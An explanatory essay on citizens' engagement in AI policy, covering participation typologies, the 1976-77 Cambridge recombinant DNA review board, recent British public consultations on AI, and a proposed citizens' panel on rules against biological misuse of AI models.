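Public engagement is any organised exchange in which members of the public learn about, comment on or help decide a policy question. It ranges from leaflets delivered to homes to citizens' boards that question scientists for months. It can start before officials finish writing a rule, whereas publishing the rule usually lets people object only afterwards. Organisers in Britain have tried several forms of public engagement on AI, mostly to ask how the police, hospitals and security agencies should use the technology. Panels on what to do when AI helps hackers or makers of biological weapons are very hard to find.

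### Informing, consulting, deliberating and deciding

Suppose a hospital wants to close its emergency department at night. It can inform residents with a leaflet or consult them with a questionnaire. It can ask 30 of them to deliberate, which means questioning doctors and accountants over two weekends and discussing the choice together before giving advice. Or it can let residents decide in a binding vote.

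Rowe and Frewer (2005), in *A Typology of Public Engagement Mechanisms*, sort public engagement exercises by the direction in which information flows. In communication it flows from the sponsor to the public, in consultation from the public to the sponsor without dialogue, and in participation both ways, so that people on either side may change their minds. They list more than 100 named methods, many nearly identical, and reduce them to 14 classes.

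One way to judge a public engagement exercise is by how well it collects and shares information. The sponsor should collect all the relevant information from the right people, pass it to everyone who needs it and, if the sponsor wants a joint answer, combine the contributions. By this standard, a survey fails if it reaches only people with strong opinions, and a panel fails if its members can't follow the experts.

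Rowe and Frewer's test leaves out power, the main concern of Sherry Arnstein, an American writer on urban policy. In 1969 she arranged eight kinds of participation as a ladder, which the University of Waterloo's *Image Description* shows in three groups. The bottom two rungs, manipulation and therapy, are not participation. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, are tokenism. Only the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, give citizens real power. Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* explains that placation lets citizens advise while the powerful keep the right to decide. Connection Newspapers' *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* reprints her complaint that "participation without redistribution of power is an empty and frustrating process for the powerless".

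| Activity | Example | Rowe and Frewer's term | Arnstein's rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informing | A leaflet or a system card | Communication | Informing |
| Consulting | A survey | Consultation | Consultation |
| Deliberating | A citizens' panel that gives advice | Participation | Usually placation |
| Deciding | A board on which citizens hold most of the votes | Participation | Delegated power or citizen control |

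According to Dean (2017), in *Beyond radicalism and resignation*, most typologies either rank forms of participation by legitimacy or sort them by design. Arnstein's ladder ranks them by legitimacy, which helps an invited citizen decide whether it is worth taking part. Rowe and Frewer's typology sorts them by design, which helps an organiser choose a method.

The ladder is less convincing as a ranking from worse to better. Few people would want a dozen strangers to have the final say on whether to publish a method for making a virus more dangerous, because everyone else would share the risk. On national security, good advice that officials have to respond to may be a better aim than citizen control.

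### Missing facts and different values

Officials sometimes assume that people worry about a technology because they don't know enough about it. Researchers call this the deficit model. It implies that better information should ease the worry.

Critics of the deficit model reply that the public knows things that experts don't. The sociologist Brian Wynne studied sheep farmers in the hills of Cumbria, in northern England, after the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident. Government scientists at first expected restrictions on selling sheep to last three weeks. They had relied on research about clay soils, but the hills had acidic peat, which kept passing radioactive caesium to the grass. Some farms remained under restrictions for more than 20 years. Farmers warned that one experiment would fail because hill sheep do badly in pens, and the scientists later abandoned it.

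People also have values that no expert can supply for them. A biologist might estimate how many dangerous requests an identity check would stop and how many honest students it would delay, but can't determine from biology how much delay is worth accepting to stop one attacker.

A British study of public attitudes to security agencies' processing of personal data suggests that facts change people's opinions but don't always reassure them. Computer Weekly's *AI in national security raises proportionality and privacy concerns* reports that people became more concerned when they learned what the agencies do, such as collecting facial recognition data. But Powell, Oswald and Janjeva (2025), in *UK Public Attitudes to National Security Data Processing*, think telling people how the agencies are supervised would probably increase trust. An organiser who wanted only to reassure people could describe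 the supervision and not mention the facial recognition data.

Neither view is enough for AI's security risks. The public lacks facts about them, as the opinion polls suggest, and people can't learn from everyday experience how close a model is to helping with a biological weapon. A panel would have to teach its members a good deal before asking what they think.

### The Cambridge board of 1976–77

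The best precedent comes from Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a board of residents judged recombinant DNA research, which joins DNA from different organisms. Scientists disagreed about whether an altered bacterium might escape from a laboratory and make people ill. Harvard was planning a laboratory for this research at safety level P3, the second strictest of four.

*Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) recounts that Harvard announced a public meeting about the laboratory in a local newspaper's classified ads, without mentioning recombinant DNA, and few people came. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had fought Harvard for years, took up the matter in June 1976 after one of his secretaries noticed an article about it.

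After two public meetings, the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, according to *Current Opinion* from Science for the People, a left-wing group that had criticised the research. The council also set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to study the hazards, and later extended the moratorium, which was still in force when the board reported in January 1977.

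City manager James Sullivan chose the board's members. He explained in a letter to the city council (City of Cambridge, 1976) that he had considered mixing supporters and opponents with a few neutral citizens. He rejected this because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of scientists, since the problem had arisen from a dispute among scientists and he doubted he could find any without preconceived views.

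He picked nine residents from different parts of the city. They included a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a member of a neighbourhood committee, a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases and two former city councillors. The city's health commissioner was the first chairman. By the time of the report, the board had eight members and former mayor Daniel Hayes was its chairman, probably because the commissioner, who was due to receive its advice, had stepped aside.

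The board was slightly less neutral than Sullivan had hoped. One member was Sheldon Krimsky, a scholar at Tufts University whom Scheffler describes as aligned with Science for the People. The board was also not typical of the city, since its members included an infectious-disease specialist, a structural engineer and a former mayor.

The board had to judge whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge. It could hire consultants, ask for laboratory plans and request reports from the safety committees at Harvard and MIT. According to Cambridge Day, a local newspaper, the board met twice a week for four months and ran itself like a jury, hearing arguments from both sides. *A Controversy On Tape*, a history of the debate, describes the members cross-examining experts. Scientists had to show "beyond all reasonable doubt" that the research was safe for the city.

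In its report, the board recommended allowing P3 research under the safety guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, but with extra precautions. Dalton, in the Harvard student newspaper article *DNA, Eventually*, says the most important was probably the requirement that P3 experiments use a weakened host, such as a strain of bacteria that rarely survives outside a laboratory. The biochemist Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, thought this requirement strict enough for P4 work. But he praised the board, as did the biologist George Wald, who opposed the research.

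The council debated the recommendations in public. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Vellucci proposed a complete ban. When that failed, he joined the other eight councillors in approving the board's eight proposals. The new law created a five-member committee to oversee the research. According to the National Library of Medicine, each institution's review board had to include laboratory technicians as well as scientists, and workers had to have safety training.

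The board would rank as placation on Arnstein's ladder because it could only advise, yet the council adopted all of the board's proposals. An advisory panel can have a lot of influence if an elected body has asked it a question, is waiting for the answer and has the power to act on it.

### What happened after the Cambridge law

Some scientists resented the new rules. The virologist David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate, complained to MIT that the city had forbidden work that the NIH allowed. "We need to be cloning now," he wrote. The city's health commissioner, Melvin Chalfen, was unsympathetic and thought that if safe enough organisms didn't exist, scientists had a reason to create them.

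Biotechnology companies later found that the rules made Cambridge a more predictable place to set up. In 1980 the young company Biogen considered several cities and chose Cambridge, although Cambridge had stricter rules than its neighbours. One internal document explained that in Cambridge "the battle […] has been fought", while the surrounding communities were uncertain. The Genetics Institute, another company, first tried to set up in neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules. The company dismissed earlier safety fears as the work of radicals and attention-seeking politicians, and one of its founders offered to swallow anything the laboratory made. Two hundred residents came to a meeting about the plan, the city would not issue a permit, and the company gave up on the site.

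Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that the strict Cambridge law unexpectedly created a business-friendly environment that anchored the industry there. The law was surely not the only cause. Biogen's American advisers also insisted on being close to Harvard and MIT, and by 1982 the city badly wanted jobs and tax revenue.

When the board met again in 1980 to consider Biogen's plans, by asking questions the residents also discovered a problem that outsiders might have missed. Wooden sewers more than 100 years old served many nearby homes and often leaked into basements. Biogen agreed to sterilise its waste before releasing it.

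The city accidentally repealed the rules in 1978, and by the spring of 1979 the oversight committee had lost too many members to enforce anything. Biogen's application revived both the rules and the committee. Local rules on recombinant DNA then spread, and 90 communities around Boston had them by 2024.

### Conditions that secret AI risks lack

The Cambridge board could do its work because most of the information it needed was public. The NIH guidelines had come out that June, and respected scientists on both sides were free to testify against each other, so one expert could correct another's exaggeration the same evening. By contrast, after OpenAI and Anthropic found the undisclosed weaknesses in encryption, hardly anyone outside the companies and governments could have given a citizens' board a second opinion.

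The research also had no obvious adversary. People feared an accident, so describing the laboratory's air filters helped residents and harmed nobody. But a panel that publicly discussed how an AI model's biological safeguards work might help someone get around them.

Cambridge also had legal power over the activity. Massachusetts cities could stop anything that endangered public health, and the state's highest court later upheld another Cambridge rule, on toxic chemicals, after a company studying them for the US Defense Department challenged it. No city can do much about an AI model that runs in another state or country, and the US federal government's checks are officially voluntary.

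Finally, the riskier research stopped while the board deliberated. AI companies release new models every few weeks, so a board that spent four months reviewing one model might reach its verdict after the company had replaced that model.

### Public exercises on AI

In November 2023 the British government held an international summit on the risks of the most capable AI models. The campaign group Connected by Data recruited 11 members of the public for a People's Panel on AI to follow the AI Fringe, a series of events around the summit. The members questioned experts and then recommended, among other things, a global body to govern AI, more public information and help for workers. The summit was largely about misuse and loss of control, but the panel's advice covered AI in general. The governments at the summit had no duty to respond to it.

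*AI and the Missions for Government* (Harris, Kinsella and Mendez-Sayer, 2024) describes dialogues about public services. In September 2024, ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, and its partners paid 40 people £180 each to attend a one-day workshop, 21 in Liverpool and 19 in Cambridge. Participants watched short videos beforehand, then discussed health, education, policing, and energy in groups of seven or eight with AI specialists.

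They generally wanted AI to do paperwork and assist staff, with a person making the important decisions. They also asked for independent regulators that included members of the public. Their request closest to national security was for strong protection against cyber threats and fraud involving AI. ai@cam planned to use the findings in its own policy work, but the dialogue was not linked to a particular government decision.

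The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, ran the public engagement exercise that came closest to the work of security agencies. Its security centre commissioned a survey and a panel of 33 citizens on how these agencies process personal data. Savanta's *Perceptions of Automated Data Sharing for National Security* (2025) reports a survey sample of 3,035 UK adults, questioned online from 31 October into November 2024, and a separate sample of 519 people aged 18 to 24.

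Powell and colleagues found strong support for this processing, though much less among young and vulnerable adults. The public did not consider automated analysis less intrusive than analysis by people, and cared as much about accuracy and fairness as about privacy. They wanted strong oversight of every kind of processing but knew very little about existing oversight. Computer Weekly reports that 61% understood the agencies' work only slightly or not at all, and 7% understood it a lot.

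Brian Leveson, the commissioner who oversees the agencies' use of surveillance powers, chaired a discussion of the study's results. It is unclear whether he or the agencies changed anything in response.

*Citizen Consultation on the Police Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the British security research centre CENTRIC, was much larger. CENTRIC surveyed 10,114 people aged 14 and over online between April and June 2025. It asked about 32 possible uses of AI, from answering emergency calls to finding terrorists.

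Most respondents (61.3%) supported police use of AI, and 19.1% opposed it. They readily accepted its use to identify terrorists and people who sexually exploit children, but were least willing to have it handle emergency calls. They worried most that the police would blame AI for mistakes, and they expected independent oversight even for the uses they accepted. About three-quarters (75.5%) supported a compulsory accountability check before the police deployed an AI system, and fewer than 20% believed such checks already existed.

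CENTRIC wrote its recommendations for the Home Office and the police. It already advises police forces on AI accountability, so it had some interest in finding that people wanted it. But the Turing Institute's study also found that people wanted strong oversight, which makes CENTRIC's result more believable.

| Exercise | Participants | Activity | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's Panel on AI, 2023 | 11 | Deliberating | AI in general |
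| ai@cam dialogues, 2024 | 40 | Deliberating | The state's own use of AI |
| Turing Institute study, 2024–25 | 3,554 in the survey, 33 on the panel | Consulting and deliberating | The state's own use of AI |
| CENTRIC consultation, 2025 | 10,114 | Consulting | The state's own use of AI |

### The lack of panels on misuse

None of these exercises asked citizens how to limit the misuse of dual-use models, and no well-known panel or citizens' assembly of 2025 or 2026 seems to have done so. *Developing the Citizen Summit Method* describes summits that researchers in Europe held with citizens on how to protect both national security and human rights, so security is not too sensitive a subject for the public. But those summits were also about what the state does to its own citizens.

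Part of the explanation is who benefits from consulting the public. A police force that wants to use facial recognition needs the public to tolerate it, so it has a reason to ask people what they would accept. A developer that limits access to a model doesn't need public permission, and a panel might tell it to limit access further. Responsibility for misuse is also spread across companies and agencies, so no single one has to organise a panel or respond to it.

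Secrecy makes matters worse. Organisers can fully describe a police camera, but they can't obtain the government's test results for a new AI model, let alone share them. They may also worry about drawing attention to a method of attack.

Nearly everyone opposes biological attacks, but people disagree about what to give up to prevent one. Stricter filters on an AI model may slow vaccine research. Releasing a hacking model only to selected companies may protect their customers before a small hospital. Citizens can help with such choices even though they can't tell whether a test of the model was sound.

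### A model panel on biological misuse

Suppose the British government is considering a law requiring AI companies to check the identity and employer of anyone who wants detailed help with virus research. The checks might stop an attacker. They would also delay students, independent scientists and researchers from poorer countries, and create a list of people who study dangerous viruses.

A panel could advise on this law without knowing any secret method. It should examine the rule rather than a particular model, because the rule will still matter after companies replace today's models. Forty people would be enough, seated at five tables of eight, about the size of the groups in the ai@cam workshops. The organisers should choose members by lot to resemble the population in age, region, education and attitude to AI, which would make the panel a "mini-public". They should also pay members so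 that people with little money can afford to come. Three weekends spread over two months would leave time to read and to ask for missing information.

The members need different amounts of each kind of information.

| Information | What the members receive |
|---|---|
| That the risk exists | A full explanation in plain language |
| How large and near it is | A range of estimates, with the reasons experts disagree |
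| The evidence | Summaries of tests and incidents, checked by an independent person who has seen the originals |
| The method | Nothing |
| The rules and people that decide | The draft law, the companies' present rules, and the names of those who will accept or reject the panel's advice |

#### The briefers

People inside and outside the government should brief the panel. AISI could explain its tests, and a developer could explain its filters. The members should also hear from a biosecurity specialist who thinks the danger is close, a laboratory scientist who thinks AI can't replace practical skill, a virologist whose work the checks would delay, and someone who worries about the list of names. A small group with equally varied opinions should approve the written material. The members should be able to call further witnesses, as the Cambridge board could hire consultants.

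Giving panel members security clearances would be a mistake. Vetting would exclude some people and make the panel less representative of the population. Those who passed could not publicly explain any reasons that depended on classified information.

#### Scenarios in place of secrets

Invented scenarios could stand in for the secret evidence. For this panel there might be three:

- The model saves an experienced virologist a few days of reading but gives a beginner nothing useful.
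- The model lets a biology graduate do work that used to require a specialist.
- The model can guide someone with no scientific training through most of the work.

The panel members would decide what restrictions they wanted for the model's abilities in each scenario. They might reject identity checks in the first, want them for advanced virology in the second, and keep the model off the market in the third. Officials who had seen the secret results would then say which scenario was closest to the truth, and the panel's advice for that scenario would apply.

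This divides the work sensibly, because the panel supplies the values and the officials supply the facts. But officials who wanted strict checks could pick the third scenario regardless of the evidence. An independent reviewer with a security clearance should therefore look at the evidence and publicly confirm or dispute their choice. Attackers would learn roughly what the model can do, but not how to do it.

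The scenarios should not name real pathogens or describe laboratory steps, and a biosecurity specialist should read them before the panel members do. CENTRIC's 32 uses of AI show that people's answers can be quite different from one short scenario to another. But scenarios only help with dangers that somebody has imagined. If the secret evidence fits none of the three scenarios, the officials should say so and call the panel back.

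#### Measures of success

A panel of 40 can't measure public opinion. If 60% of the population favours a check, a random sample of 40 people has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way:

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 40) ≈ 0.15

A survey of 1,000 people would reduce the margin of error to about 3 percentage points. The organisers could run both a survey and a panel, as the Turing Institute did, using the survey to estimate how many people hold each view and the panel to learn why they hold it.

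The panel's quality is harder to measure. A short test before and after the briefings would show whether members had learned the basic facts. Rowe and Frewer's standard also requires checking whether the panel heard from everyone with something relevant to say. For example, if a laboratory technician complains afterwards that nobody asked about stolen passwords, that is a real fault in the panel.

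The organisers could also run a second panel with different briefers. If one panel wanted strict checks and the other wanted none, the briefers probably had too much influence. A small difference would be weak evidence of this, since chance alone can easily make two random groups of 40 differ by about 20 percentage points.

After a year, an evaluator chosen by neither the government nor the companies should report on what they did with the panel's advice. The panel can succeed without officials accepting all of its advice, but they should have answered each recommendation with reasons that make sense to someone who disagrees.

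### Objections to citizens' panels

#### Competence

Most citizens know very little about virology and wouldn't become experts in a few weekends. According to Cambridge Day, nobody on the Cambridge board had experience in biology research either, yet scientists on both sides respected its work. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because several members had worked in medicine and the board had months to learn. A panel chosen by lot would need more help and an easier question.

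The members of the model panel would have to decide how much inconvenience a given danger justifies. Experts have no special authority on that question. The specialists who reviewed the bird flu papers knew far more than any citizens' panel would, and they still disagreed. The panel would not have to judge whether a test of an AI model was well designed.

#### Manipulation by briefers

People who learn nearly everything they know about a subject in three weekends depend heavily on whoever teaches them. According to Cambridge Day, the scientists who favoured the research had the more polished argument, but the existing data also supported them. An agenda can also steer people without anyone intending it. Many participants in the ai@cam workshops began by worrying about job losses, but Harris and colleagues note that the focus on overworked public services moved the discussion away from that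 subject.

Opposing briefers, outside witnesses and a second panel would reduce the danger. Publishing all the briefing material would also help, because critics who weren't at the briefings could point out omissions. These protections are weakest for secret evidence. If everyone who has seen a test works for the company or agency that ran it, the panel may hear the same interpretation from several people. The independent reviewer is therefore essential, and should be free to tell the panel if officials are exaggerating.

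If all three scenarios described a powerful model, the members would probably ask for strict rules even if the real model were mediocre, so at least one scenario should describe a less capable model.

#### Lack of influence

Governments often hear a panel's advice and then do what they had already planned. *Maximising the policy impact of PE*, a paper on public engagement with science and technology, notes that researchers widely recognise a lack of credible evidence about how such engagement affects policy. It suggests that effects may be hard to find mainly because political institutions don't formally record how they use the advice. Panels may therefore still influence policy, but the lack of evidence gives busy people little reason to join one.

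Cambridge's council had the power to act, had paused the riskier research and was waiting for the board's report. A national government probably won't pause AI development for a panel, but it could set the panel's question before drafting the law. It could also promise to publish, within 60 days, whether it accepts each recommendation and why. If no minister will promise even that, the organisers probably shouldn't ask 40 people to spend their weekends on a panel.
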